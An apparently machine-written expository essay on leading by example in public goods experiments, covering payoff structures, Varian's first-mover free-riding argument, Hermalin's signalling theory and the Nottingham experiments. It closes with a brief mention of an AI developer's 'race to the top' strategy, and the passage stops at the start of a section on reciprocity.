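# Leading by example in public goods experiments, and whether an AI developer can lead this way

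## The public goods game with a first mover

Leading by example means influencing other people by visibly doing something costly before they act. A donor who announces a large gift before an appeal opens to the public leads in this way, and so does a country that cuts its emissions while its neighbours are still negotiating. Economists have studied the practice in the laboratory for more than twenty years, mostly with the public goods game, in which each player keeps money or puts it into a common project that pays every member of the group. In the version with a leader, one player contributes first, and the others, called followers, see the amount before they choose their own. The leader cannot give orders, and can punish or reward others only if the experimenter adds that power.

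Researchers disagree about whether and why a leader raises what the group gives, and about what she gains or loses by leading. At least one company, the AI developer Anthropic, has built a strategy on the hope that leading works. It speaks of a "race to the top", in which it takes costly safety measures first and rivals then copy them.

### The payoffs

At the start of a round each player receives some tokens, her endowment, and decides how many to contribute. Everyone's earnings follow the same rule:

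earnings = endowment − own contribution + MPCR × total contributions of the group

MPCR stands for marginal per capita return: what each member, the giver included, earns when one token goes into the project. Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, used groups of four, 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4, figures that recur across the literature. Writing g for a contribution, player i then earns

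π_i = 20 − g_i + 0.4 × (g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)

A player who keeps a token gets 1 point. If she puts it in the project instead, each of the four players gets 0.4 points, so the group gets 1.6 but she ends up 0.6 worse off. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) gives the two bounds that make the game a social dilemma. The marginal per capita return (MPCR), here 0.4, must be below 1, so that the giver loses points, and above 1/N in a group of N, so that the group gains. For four players the lower bound is 0.25.

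If players give either everything or nothing, a round can go like this:

| What the four players do | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | The group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | – | 20 | 80 |
| All give 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three give 20, one gives nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One gives 20, three give nothing | 8 | 28 | 92 |

The group earns the most when all four players give their 20 tokens, which leaves each with 32 points. A player who keeps his tokens while the other three give theirs earns 44, and each of the others earns 8 points less. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 points less by giving his 20 tokens than by keeping them. If none of the others gives, for example, he earns 8 points by giving and 20 by keeping.

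### Why the order of play should not matter

Suppose that every player cares only about her own earnings, and that all of them know this about one another. Backward induction, which means working out the last decision before the earlier ones, then implies that no one contributes. When the followers choose, the leader's tokens are already in the project. If she gave all 20, each follower gets 8 points from them whether or not he contributes, and each token he adds still loses him 0.6 points. So he gives nothing, and he would do the same whatever the leader gave. The leader can foresee that her contribution won't bring in anyone else's and that she would lose 0.6 points on each token, so she gives nothing either, and everyone earns 20 points.

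Playing ten rounds does not give players a reason to contribute if they know which round is the last. In the tenth round there is no future cooperation to protect, so nobody gives. Players then have no reason to give in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. Yu and Kocher (2020) point out in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity* that adding a first mover makes the game partly sequential but does not change the incentives.

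Predicting that the leader will give nothing requires a stronger assumption than predicting that the followers will. Followers give nothing if they care only about money, but the leader must also believe that the followers care only about money. Suppose she expects each of the three followers to add m tokens for every extra token of hers, where m is the matching rate. Her extra token costs 1 point and brings back 0.4 × (1 + 3m), which is more than 1 when m exceeds one half. A leader with no concern for anyone else would then put in all 20. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, make a similar point about their own design: even a selfish player may do well to contribute if she expects others to respond to contributions.

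### How people play without a leader

The usual comparison for a leader experiment is the simultaneous game, in which all players decide without seeing one another's choices. Players give something at first, then less and less over repeated rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, ran it for ten rounds with 140 students in Zurich, using the payoffs above and reshuffling the groups after every round. Contributions started at about 8 of the 20 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens a round, with declines in all six sessions.

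Fischbacher and Gächter cite an older experiment as evidence that the students were not simply learning that giving does not pay. James Andreoni had players start the game afresh, and contributions went back up. If the players had learned to keep their money, contributions would probably have stayed low.

Their own explanation relies on conditional cooperators, players who contribute more when others contribute more, or when they expect others to. Much of the evidence that such people exist comes from the strategy method, in which a player commits in advance to a response for every situation she might face. Fischbacher and colleagues had 44 students fill in a table stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution, from 0 to 20, that the other three members of their group might make. Each student also made one ordinary contribution. A four-sided die then picked the group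 member whose table would count; for the other three, the ordinary contribution counted. If those three had given 4, 6 and 8, an average of 6, and the fourth had written 5 in the entry for 6, she contributed 5 tokens. Any entry could therefore cost real money. The students played only once, so nobody could build a reputation.

Half of the participants (22) were conditional cooperators. Thirteen, about 30%, wrote zero in every entry. Six gave more as the others gave more, up to about 10 tokens, and then gave less. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most tended to give less than the others, and about 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above what the others gave.

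Giving somewhat less than they expect from others is enough to produce the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter summarized the tables of their own 140 students in a single average rule, which is to give about 1 token plus 0.425 for each token that the others give on average. If a group following this rule starts at 8 tokens, and each member expects the others to give what they gave last time, contributions fall to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1. The real decline was slower because people revised their expectations only part of the way towards what they had just seen. Contributions can fall this way even without outright free-riders. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who matched their expectations exactly, contributions stayed at 8.

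A leader might stop the decline in contributions if conditional cooperators try to match what she gives. Or she might be the first to be undercut, since people who like to give a little less than others will probably give a little less than she does.

### The standard leader experiment

Gächter and Renner's design is close to the standard form. They put 96 students at the University of Erfurt into 24 groups of four. Half of the groups had a leader, and half played the simultaneous game. A random draw decided who led. In each of ten rounds, the leader chose a contribution, and her three followers saw it before choosing their own at the same time. At the end of the round, everyone learned the group's total. The players stayed anonymous and could not talk. The instructions referred to the participant who decides first and never used the words "leader" and "follower".

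People who volunteer to lead may be more generous or more persuasive than average, so a group that does well under a volunteer might be responding to her character rather than her example. Choosing the leader at random removes that explanation. But the design allows only a rather limited form of leadership, since followers learn only how much a stranger contributed.

Experiments differ in whether the same person leads throughout. Gächter and Renner kept one leader for all ten rounds, while Yu and Kocher drew a new one each round within groups that stayed the same. Rotating the role may reduce contributions. In the 14 experimental datasets that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled, contributions as a share of the endowment were about 13 to 17 percentage points lower when the role rotated, but the experiments also differed in other ways that a regression can only partly correct for.

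Groups can also stay fixed or mix between rounds. In a fixed group, a follower may give in one round to keep the leader generous in later ones, so giving that looks like goodwill may be strategic. Mixing strangers every round, as Fischbacher and Gächter did in their leaderless game, weakens this motive, and playing only one round removes it. Eisenkopf and Kölpin included only experiments with fixed groups, so their averages reflect any extra giving from this motive. It is probably not the only reason followers respond to the leader, because in the tenth and final round of Gächter and Renner's experiment, followers still tended to give more when the leader had given more.

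The strategy method is easy to use in this setting. Each follower fills in a table showing what he would give if the leader gave 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens. The experimenter then learns how followers would respond to examples that live leaders rarely set. In Gächter and Renner's first round, for instance, no leader gave less than 5 tokens, so that round can't show how followers respond to a leader who starts by giving nothing. Eisenkopf and Kölpin list three leader studies that used the method, by Gächter and colleagues in 2012, Frackenpohl and colleagues in 2016, and Cartwright and Patel in 2010, and report that followers' contributions in them rose with the leader's. However, when Fischbacher and Gächter compared such tables with live play in the simultaneous game, the same students cooperated more in live rounds than their tables predicted, especially in the early rounds.

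### Three measures of success

The obvious test of a leader is whether groups with one contribute more in total than groups without one. In Gächter and Renner's study, members gave an average of 9.64 tokens in groups with a leader and 10.24 in groups without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, pooled data from several experiments do show higher contributions in groups with a leader.

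In the same experiment, followers gave 1.63 tokens a round less than their leader. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, combined the results of many experiments and found that followers gave about 79% of what the leader gave. Because every member draws the same income from the project, a follower who gives 1.63 tokens less than the leader earns 1.63 points more. Gächter and Renner call this the leader's curse.

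The gap can be small even when the matching rate is zero. If followers give 8 tokens whatever the leader does, a leader who gives 9 gives only one token more than they do, but her contribution has not influenced theirs.

A leader who earns less than her followers can still gain by leading. Suppose she gives 20 and they give 15 each. She earns 26 points and each of them earns 31. If the same four people would have given only 5 each without a leader, they would have earned 23, so she is 3 points better off for having led. The third measure is therefore the leader's earnings compared with those of a member of a leaderless group. Putting Gächter and Renner's averages into the payoff formula gives about 24.6 points a round for a leader, 26.2 for a follower and 26.1 for a member of a leaderless group. These figures leave out what players earned in a separate task, guessing the others' average contribution,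 which paid 20 points in any round where the guess came within half a token. With twelve groups on each side the comparison is rough, but in this experiment leading lowered the leader's earnings and barely raised the followers'.

### Four views of what an example does

One view is that moving first invites free-riding, because once the leader has committed her tokens, the others can share the return on them and keep their own. Another is that the example is a signal: when the leader knows more than her followers about the project's value, her contribution persuades them that the project is worth their money. A third is that followers reciprocate, giving because the leader gave, even when they would earn more by keeping their tokens. Other researchers think an example needs to be backed by power. In support, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2004) found in *Leadership and cooperation in public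 goods experiments* that leaders raised contributions most when they could exclude members from the group.

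## The view that moving first invites others to free-ride

In the standard game, a selfish follower gives nothing whatever the leader does, so the leader's contribution cannot make him give less. A stronger version of the free-riding view holds that a visible first contribution can make others give less than they otherwise would. For that to happen among selfish players, the project must have diminishing returns, meaning that each token adds less to everyone's earnings than the one before it. For example, a household that would have bought the first lamp for a dark street may see little point in buying a second once a neighbour has put one up.

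### Committing to give little

The economist Hal Varian studied sequential giving in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* and a 1994 article, *Sequential contributions to public goods*. He concluded that having one person contribute first never raises the total given to a public good and sometimes lowers it, because the first mover can gain by committing to give little.

Take two players who each earn

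a × ln(G) − own contribution

where G is the sum of both contributions, ln is the natural logarithm, and a measures how much the player values the project. Let a be 10 for player 1 and 8 for player 2. A little more of the project is worth a/G per unit to a player and costs 1 per unit, so each player wants the total to grow until it reaches his or her own a. Acting alone, player 1 would give 10 and player 2 would give 8.

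If they choose at the same time, player 1 gives 10 and player 2 gives nothing. Player 1 would rather give nothing and let player 2 give 8, but she can't convince him that she would give nothing. At a total of 8, the project's marginal value to her is still 10/8 = 1.25, so she would want to add more. Player 2 can therefore give nothing and leave her to pay for the whole project.

Moving first lets player 1 commit to giving nothing. Once her turn is over, player 2 does best by giving 8. If she gave 3 instead, he would give only 5, so she would have less money and the total would still be 8. Her only real alternative is to pay for everything herself, which earns her less.

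| Order of play | Player 1 gives | Player 2 gives | Total | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 10 | 0 | 10 | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Player 1 first | 0 | 8 | 8 | 20.8 | 8.6 |
| Player 2 first | 0 + 10 in reply | 0 | 10 | 13.0 | 18.4 |

When player 1 moves first, the total falls from 10 to 8. She gains 7.8 and player 2 loses 9.8. A total of 18 would maximize their joint earnings, so the players fall well short in any order. Parents who spend their savings because they expect their children to support them in old age exploit the same advantage of moving first.

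The total falls only if the keener player goes first and the other player is nearly as keen. If a were 3 for player 2, player 1 would earn only 10 × ln(3) = 11.0 by leaving the project to him, so she would pay for it herself and earn 13.0. With these payoffs, she free-rides as long as her a is less than about 2.7 times his.

The players may also avoid the harmful order if they can choose who goes first. Varian showed that if they bid for the first move, the player who values the project least wins. In the example, player 2 would pay up to 9.8 to go first and player 1 up to 7.8, so player 2 wins and the total stays at 10. Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) ran experiments in which players chose when to contribute, and found that the players avoided the harmful order and tended to wait.

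Players can raise the total by committing early to subsidize each other's contributions rather than to give a fixed sum. A subsidy makes it cheaper for the other player to contribute, whereas a gift makes his contribution less valuable to him. In another of Varian's games, each player first names the rate at which she will subsidize the other, and then both contribute. In the example, this brings the total to 18, with player 1 bearing 10 of the cost and player 2 bearing 8.

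### What second movers do when the first mover gives nothing

In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (2002), Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund tested the prediction with 126 students at the University of Wisconsin, 42 in each of three games. Students played in pairs for 14 rounds. They changed partners every round, and no two people met more than twice. Each could buy up to 20 units of a joint investment at 10 cents a unit. Acting alone, one member of the pair would do best to buy 9 units and the other to buy 8. Selfish players would therefore buy 9 in total if they chose at the same time, and 8 if the player who would buy 9 alone went first.

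The actual averages were 8.55 units when players chose at the same time and 7.15 when the keener player went first. The gap was larger than predicted at first but shrank with practice, and the averages in the last five rounds were 7.16 and 6.55. The players also shared the cost far more evenly than selfish players would. First movers bought 3.12 units on average and second movers 4.02, and only 17% of pairs in the last five rounds ended with the first mover buying nothing and the second buying 8.

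Many second movers refused to be exploited. If the first mover bought nothing and the second mover bought 8 units, the first mover earned $1.14 and the second mover earned 35 cents. If neither bought anything, both earned nothing. When the first mover had bought nothing, second movers also bought nothing in about 31% of cases, often enough that a first mover could earn more on average by contributing something.

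Generous first movers did not get much in return, however. In the 24 cases where the first mover bought 8 or more units, the second mover bought 1.5 units on average, with a median of zero. The project was already as large as a selfish second mover would want, so buying any more would have been a sacrifice.

In the third game, called best-shot, only the larger of the two contributions determined the size of the project. If both players were selfish, the first mover would again buy nothing and the second would buy 8, for the same earnings as before. This time 61% of pairs did so in the last five rounds, and second movers answered a zero with a zero only about 11% of the time. The players can't usefully split the cost in this game, because the smaller contribution adds nothing. Andreoni and colleagues concluded that people judge a selfish move by what the first mover could have done instead,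 and tolerate it more when a fair alternative was hard to find. If so, free-riding by going first should work best on projects that one party has to pay for alone.

### A larger predicted fall

Because a predicted difference of one unit is hard to detect, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2010) made the players less alike in *Sequential vs. simultaneous contributions to public goods*. They recruited 192 students in Nottingham, who played 15 rounds in randomly re-formed pairs, with 17 tokens each per round. In the first three of the experiment's six versions, the high-value player would contribute 15 tokens if acting alone, and the low-value player would contribute 6.

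| Order of play | Predicted total | Actual total | High-value player's predicted earnings | High-value player's actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 15 | 14.3 | 1150 | 1289 |
| High-value player first | 6 | 10.2 | 1340 | 1203 |
| Low-value player first | 15 | 13.3 | 1150 | 1293 |

Pairs gave about 4 fewer tokens in total when the high-value player went first than when both players chose at the same time. The drop was less than half the predicted 9 tokens, but more than a quarter of what pairs gave when they chose at the same time. Unlike in the Wisconsin experiment, the drop lasted. In the last five rounds, pairs gave an average of 12.6 tokens when they chose at the same time and 8.4 when the high-value player went first. The students in each version played in four separate pools of eight, and every pool in which the high-value player went first averaged less than every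 pool in the other two versions.

This is the best laboratory evidence that moving first can lower the total, although the players did not split the contributions as Varian's model implies. High-value first movers should have given nothing under the model, but they gave about 7.7 tokens on average and the second movers gave about 2.5, based on the individual averages that Gächter and colleagues report. When the same types of player chose at the same time, they gave 10.5 and 3.8. So the first movers gave somewhat less, and the second movers also gave less instead of making up the difference. That makes sense for a selfish second mover, because a first contribution of 6 tokens or more already provides as much of the project as he would fund himself. In 60% of these games, the second mover gave exactly the amount that maximized his own earnings.

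The first mover's advantage did not appear. The high-value player should have earned 190 points more by going first than in the simultaneous game, but she earned 86 fewer. The threat of refusal probably explains part of this. When the low-value player went first, second movers gave less than would have maximized their own earnings in 49% of games, mostly after a first contribution of 0, 1 or 2 tokens. When the high-value player went first, they did so in only 9% of games, but that figure may understate the threat, because a first mover who expects a refusal has reason to give enough to avoid one.

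In the other three versions, the low-value player got so little from the project that he would contribute only 2 tokens if he were the only contributor. If both players were selfish, the high-value player would contribute all 15 tokens regardless of who went first, and the totals were close to 15 in all three versions. When the high-value player went first, she gave about 13 tokens and her partner gave about 1. She earned 1164 points, compared with 1321 when she went second. A second mover can punish a stingy first mover by giving less, but a generous first mover is compensated only if the second mover chooses to reward her, and few did. Someone who cares far more about a project than anyone else may therefore fund nearly all of it, even though her going first does not shrink the project.

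### Why the standard leader experiment does not test this argument

These games have diminishing returns, unlike Gächter and Renner's experiment, which uses the standard public goods game. In the standard game, the marginal per capita return stays at 0.4 however much the group has already given, so the leader's contribution does not change a follower's material incentives. With diminishing returns, the leader's contribution reduces what a follower gains from adding his own, so a selfish follower who would otherwise have given something gives less.

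Followers in the standard game usually give less than their leader, but her gift gives them no financial reason to cut back, so it cannot have crowded theirs out in this sense. For the same reason, followers giving more after a generous example is not evidence against Varian. Whether his argument applies outside the laboratory depends on the project, particularly on whether one party's contribution makes the next party's less valuable.

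### Countries that cut emissions alone

Economists have made a similar argument about pollution that crosses borders. In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) considered two countries that both benefit from lower total emissions, while each pays for its own cuts. If one country cuts more than its economic interest requires, total emissions fall. The other country then gains less from further cuts of its own, so it cuts less.

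How far it eases off depends on costs as well as benefits. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, derives the other country's response to one extra unit of cuts as

B″ / (C″ − B″)

where B″ is the change in the benefit of one more unit as total cuts grow, and C″ is the change in its cost as the country's own cuts grow. B″ is negative because the benefits diminish, and C″ is positive because the cheapest cuts come first. If B″ is −1 and C″ is 1, the response is −½. When the first country cuts ten more tonnes, the second cuts five fewer, and the world is five tonnes better off. In the example with players 1 and 2, each unit always cost 1, so C″ was zero and player 2 took back the whole of any small gift.

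In Hoel's model, a country acting alone reduces total emissions, but by less than its own extra cut. If the countries are negotiating a joint agreement, the total can rise. Hoel therefore doubted that environmental groups would be wise to press their government to cut alone. But his pessimism depends partly on leaving out the response a leading country would hope for, because he mentioned setting a good example only as a possible motive and did not model how it might change what other countries do. Brandt also objects that a country that foresaw the others' reaction would have no reason to make the extra cut unless it valued lower emissions for reasons beyond its own costs and benefits, as Hoel assumed.

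Sturm and Weimann tested Hoel's model in the laboratory in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (2004). When all players decided at the same time, cuts and profits changed in the direction Hoel's model implies, though the changes were not always statistically significant. *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* tested a visible first mover. Twelve groups of five could invest in a project that harmed the group, and played ten rounds with a leader and ten without. The results point in the opposite direction, with followers investing 15% less on average when a leader set a good example.

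A country's cuts can also change other countries' costs of cutting emissions. In Golombek and Hoel's model, from *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers*, climate policy encourages the development of cleaner technology, which then spreads abroad. Cuts by some countries then don't necessarily raise emissions in others. The others still gain less from each further tonne they cut, but the new technology may make that tonne cheaper to cut.

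## The view that an example signals what the project is worth

Varian's argument assumes both players know what the project is worth to them. If only the leader knows, her followers can learn something about its worth from what she does. If a worker reads the plans for a new product and then spends her weekends working on it, her colleagues have a reason to think it will sell.

### Why followers believe effort rather than words

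Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader without authority can persuade rational people to follow her when she has reasons to mislead them. He studied a team whose members share the proceeds of their work. After the team has fixed the shares, only the leader learns how well effort will pay.

A simplified team of two shows the reasoning. Each player earns

r × (leader's effort + follower's effort) − ½ × (own effort)²

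where r is what each of them gets from one unit of effort by either. The project is either poor, with r = 1, or good, with r = 2. The harder a player already works, the more another unit of effort costs, and a selfish player stops where effort equals r. If both players knew r, each would put in 1 on a poor project and 2 on a good one.

The leader wants the follower to work hard on either project. If she could convince him that a poor project was good, he would put in 2 instead of 1, and she would earn 2.5 points instead of 1.5. She would therefore call the project good whatever she knew. The follower realizes this and ignores what she says.

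Now suppose that she works first and he sees how hard.

| Leader's effort | What the follower then believes | Leader earns if the project is poor | Leader earns if the project is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever suits her best (1 or 2) | It is poor | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | It is good | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 2.41 | It is good | 1.5 | 5.9 |

An effort of 2 can't convince the follower that the project is good, because a leader with a poor project would also put in 2 if that fooled him. At 2.41, the extra work cancels out everything she would gain by fooling him, so she won't go any higher. A leader with a good project gets twice as much back from each unit of effort, and she still does much better by convincing him. If the follower sees an effort just above 2.41, he can conclude that the project is good, and he puts in 2.

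Signalling also reduces free-riding in this example. Two players who both knew that the project was good would put in 2 each and earn 12 points together, although they could earn 16 by putting in 4 each. When only the leader knows, she puts in more to convince the follower, which raises their joint earnings to 12.7. The follower earns 6.8, up from the 6 he would have earned if both had known, while the leader earns slightly less than 6, at 5.9.

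Hermalin also considered a leader who gives up part of her payoff instead of working harder, which he called leading by sacrifice. In the example, being believed is worth 1 point to a leader with a poor project and 2 points to a leader with a good one, so giving up slightly more than 1 point would convince the follower that the project is good. The extra effort would also convince the follower, but it lowers the leader's payoff by less than 0.1 points on balance and, unlike a sacrifice, produces something.

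### Charities that announce their first gift

Varian's result implies that a charity should keep early gifts quiet, yet fundraisers often open a campaign by announcing a large one. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, objects that Varian assumes the first donor can commit to giving only once, but few fundraisers would turn down a second gift. If the first donor can give again, announcing her first gift does not change the total raised in Varian's model.

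That still does not explain why fundraisers prefer to announce donations during a campaign. Vesterlund cites a 20-hour telethon in which viewers pledged $771 an hour when the hosts read out names and amounts, and $412 or less when they did not, although the organizers did not strictly alternate the formats. Donors may enjoy the prestige of being named, but a charity could give them that by publishing their names after the campaign.

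Her explanation is that the first gift shows whether the charity is any good. In her model, a charity is equally likely to be useful or useless. Two donors have the same income, and the first can pay to find out which kind it is. The second sees the first donor's gift but not whether the first donor investigated.

Suppose each donor has an income of 100. If both knew the charity was useful, each would give 33. But when only the first donor knows, a gift of 33 doesn't prove that the charity is useful, because a first donor who hadn't investigated would give the same to draw a large gift from the second. The informed donor has to give about 43 to convince the second donor. An uninformed donor wouldn't give that much, since she sees only a 50% chance that the money will do any good.

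The second donor then gives 28.5. That is less than the 33 he would have given if both had known, because the large first gift has already met some of the need. The total is still 71.5 instead of 66.7. If nobody investigated, each would give 11. (These figures assume that useless charities announce their first gifts as often as useful ones do.)

The first donor won't investigate if investigating costs more than 19. If it costs less than 5, the model also allows an outcome in which useful charities don't announce the first gift, the first donor investigates and the second gives nothing. Vesterlund considers that outcome less likely, because a useful charity would collect less. She also shows that if both donors can investigate and the charity announces the first gift, only the first donor investigates. The model therefore explains why the leader would be better informed, which Hermalin assumes.

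Varian's argument can still apply when followers are uninformed. In Hermalin's team, one member's effort does not make another's less valuable, but Vesterlund points out that when returns diminish and the leader can give only once, a charity would often do better not to announce the first gift.

### Separating signalling from reciprocity

A follower who copies a leader may be learning from her what the project is worth, or repaying her for giving. In *After You* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2003), players gave more when those who knew the project's value went first. The followers never knew the value, so either motive could explain the result. The same three economists then ran an experiment to separate the two motives.

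Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, recruited 192 students in Nottingham. Each student was either a leader or a follower for all 18 rounds. The computer re-paired them at random, never with the same partner twice in a row or more than three times overall. In each round, a player could keep 40 pence or give it up, in which case both players received the same amount, which was equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence. The return m in the payoff formula was therefore 0, 0.75 or 1.5.

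The leader always knew what the project was worth. The experiment varied whether the follower knew too and whether he saw the leader's choice before making his own, which made four versions.

If the amount is 0, nobody should contribute, and if it is 60, even a selfish player gains 20 pence by contributing. At 30 pence the players face a social dilemma, because contributing costs the giver a net 10 pence and brings the partner 30. If both players know the amount is 30 pence and care only about money, neither contributes, whether or not the follower sees the leader's choice.

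If only the leader knows the amount and the follower cannot see what she does, he expects 30 pence on average for giving up 40, and keeps his money. The leader then contributes only at 60 pence. If he can see her choice, there is a single equilibrium, in which he copies her:

- At 0 pence, the leader keeps her 40 pence, because contributing would leave her with nothing.
- At 30 pence, she contributes. He copies her, so she receives 60 pence instead of the 40 she would have kept.
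- At 60 pence, she contributes and receives 120 pence.
- When he sees her contribute, he knows that the amount is 30 or 60 pence. The average is 45, which is more than the 40 he gives up, so he contributes.
- When he sees her keep her money, he knows that the amount is 0 and keeps his.

A session had 12 students, who could make up to 216 contributions between them. Their joint earnings would have been maximized by 148 contributions.

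| Who knew the amount | Leader's choice | Average contributions per session | Leaders contributing at 30 pence | Followers contributing at 30 pence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader only | Visible | 117.25 | 75% | 64% |
| Leader only | Hidden | 76.75 | 15% | 29% |
| Both | Visible | 80.75 | 27% | 9% |
| Both | Hidden | 86.50 | 16% | 27% |

When only the leaders knew the amount, players contributed about 50% more if followers could see the leaders' choices. Every session with visible choices had more contributions than any session with hidden ones. Followers copied 81% of leaders' contributions and 92% of their refusals. When the amount was 30 pence, a leader would break even if contributing made the follower 33 percentage points more likely to contribute. Followers were in fact 73 points more likely to contribute when the leader did.

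Followers also earned more by copying. After a leader contributed, followers who copied her earned an average of 91 pence, compared with 86 pence for those who kept their money. Over the whole session, leaders earned about £11.70 and followers £12.30 when choices were visible, compared with £10.10 and £10.40 when they were hidden. The players needed little practice, since in the first round 75% of leaders who saw 30 pence contributed and 69% of followers copied a contribution.

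When both players knew the amount, the totals with visible and hidden choices did not differ significantly. Some followers did reciprocate. When the amount was 30 pence, a third of followers contributed after the leader had contributed, and none did after she had kept her money. That response was just enough for a leader to break even, and most leaders kept their money. Followers who could see the leader's choice contributed less often than followers who had to guess it.

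The comparison is good evidence that private information made the example effective, because the rules were otherwise the same. It does not show that followers copied the leader only out of self-interest. When the follower did not know the return, seeing the leader contribute raised what he expected it to be from 30 to 45 pence, so he could reciprocate without expecting to lose money. Followers who dislike earning more than the leader would find copying easier for the same reason.

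In Gächter and Renner's experiment, everyone knew the return from the start, so the leader had nothing to signal. Leaders did not raise contributions, which fits this view. But signalling can't explain why a leader does help in other experiments with known returns.

### A conflicting result

*Leadership in Teams* (Meidinger and Villeval, 2002) tested Hermalin's theory in the laboratory and found that a leader's visible effort influenced followers more through reciprocity than through signalling.

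Potters and colleagues suggest that the two games explain the difference. When only the leader knows the amount and the follower sees her choice, their game has one equilibrium, which maximizes joint earnings and pays both players the same. Meidinger and Villeval's game was more complicated and had several equilibria, none of which maximized joint earnings or paid both players the same. Players could therefore have disagreed about what a given effort meant, or objected to how it divided the earnings.

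Meidinger and Villeval also used repeated play, which gives players more opportunity to reciprocate than random re-pairing does. These explanations are plausible, but neither experiment varied the features one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matters.

Meidinger and Villeval also tested leading by sacrifice. Giving up money was a truthful signal when the money was lost, but not when it went to the follower. In an earlier conference paper, *Leadership by Signaling in Teams* (2002), they also reported that leaders did not use payments to the follower to communicate truthfully. A selfish follower should judge the project the same way whether the money is lost or given to the follower, since the leader gives up the same sum. The results may have differed because a payment to the follower can also buy goodwill. This gives a leader with a poor project another reason to pay, so the follower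 can no longer tell her from a leader with a good one.

A later experiment supports the importance of private information. Abe, Kobayashi and Suehiro (2010) let the players' choices determine the order of play. Players who expected the team to be more productive led, and those who expected less followed. This pattern did not appear when the experimenters removed the uncertainty. It also did not appear when they changed the payoffs to include a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by not cooperating whatever the other does, so private information was not enough by itself.

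### Keeping followers partly uninformed

In the Nottingham game, a leader who knows that a contribution pays each player 30 pence can persuade a selfish follower to contribute only because the follower can't tell whether it pays 30 or 60. If he knew it was 30, he would keep his 40 pence and collect 30 from the leader's contribution, earning 70 instead of 60. *Leading the Ignorant* (Komai, 2007) argues more generally that uninformed followers don't know enough to defect profitably.

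*Leadership and Information* (Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin, 2007) shows that a leader's example can solve the free-rider problem completely if it reveals part of what she knows but not all of it. She needs exclusive access to the information but no special talent. In the Nottingham game, the leader can only contribute or not contribute, which limits what she can reveal. If she could choose among more amounts, followers might learn to tell a 30-pence contribution from a 60-pence one, and selfish followers would stop copying the 30-pence one. *An Economic Theory of Leadership* (Komai, 2004) likewise finds, in a model of voluntary giving, that expected contributions are higher when the leader can reveal only part of her information.

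*Leadership and information in a single‐shot collective action game* (Komai, Grossman and Deters, 2011) tested the idea in a game played only once, in which leaders could make a costly commitment to a project. Either everyone knew the project's return or only the leaders did. When an informed player would have done best to free-ride, groups cooperated more if only the leaders knew the return than if everyone did.

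Weber (2015) concludes in *The Economics of Effective Leadership* that a leader can sometimes do better by sharing less information. He describes the Nottingham game as a boss and a worker deciding whether to spend a weekend at the office, and notes that the worker does not mind being uninformed, because he ends up better off than if neither had come in.

The evidence that withholding information raises earnings is weaker than the evidence that it makes followers copy. Among the Nottingham groups whose followers saw the leader's choice, those with uninformed followers earned more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Uninformed followers sometimes kept their money when the amount was 60 pence, a mistake that informed followers rarely made.

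Withholding information may also fail in large groups. *Leadership based on asymmetric information* (Komai and Stegeman, 2010) shows that followers ignore a leader who does not meet a credibility condition, and that the condition is less likely to be met in large organizations. The Nottingham game suggests how this can happen. Suppose the lowest amount is 5 pence instead of 0. With one follower, a leader who contributes at 5 pence receives only 10 pence, so she keeps her 40. With nine followers who all copy her, she receives 50 pence, so she contributes at every amount. The followers then learn nothing from her contribution. They expect about 32 pence for giving up 40, so they stop copying her.

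Komai and Stegeman found that a leader with higher costs can restore credibility. If contributing cost the leader 60 pence in this example, she would no longer contribute when the amount was 5 pence, so her contribution would again show that it was at least 30. Appointing several leaders can also help.

### What the argument requires

An example can signal what the project is worth only if the leader knows something that her followers do not, and they believe that she knows it. The Nottingham experimenters read the instructions aloud, so every follower knew how well informed the leader was. Outside the laboratory, followers may have to guess. Firms in the same industry, including AI developers, may also know much the same things, in which case the others would learn little from one firm's costly step.

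Contributing must also be less attractive to the leader when the project is bad. At 0 pence, a Nottingham leader lost the whole 40 pence by contributing. Outside the laboratory, a leader might contribute to a bad project for praise, or because she enjoys giving. In the Nottingham game, a selfish follower should stop copying if he thinks that more than a quarter of leaders would contribute whatever the amount, because his expected return from contributing then falls below 40 pence. Leaders who contribute without knowing the amount count towards that quarter. Followers therefore need to know something about a leader's motives before they can learn much from her example.

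Finally, the project must have a chance of repaying a selfish follower's own costs, or good news about it won't change what he wants to do. If the highest amount in the Nottingham game had been 35 pence, he would have lost money by contributing whatever the amount was, and nothing the leader revealed could have persuaded him. In the standard public goods game, too, a selfish follower would keep his tokens even if the leader showed that each one returns 0.8 points to every player instead of 0.4.

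Hermalin's theory does not cover followers who care about more than their own earnings, and who might contribute even when they expect to lose by it. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002) made the related objection in *Leadership and Economic Theory* that his model leaves no role for inspiration.

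## The view that followers return the leader's cooperation

In the Nottingham experiment, a third of followers matched the leader's contribution even when both players knew that her contribution paid each of them 30 pence, so she had nothing to signal. On the reciprocity view, an example works through responses like these, because a leader who goes first gives people something to repay.

### When a follower matches the leader

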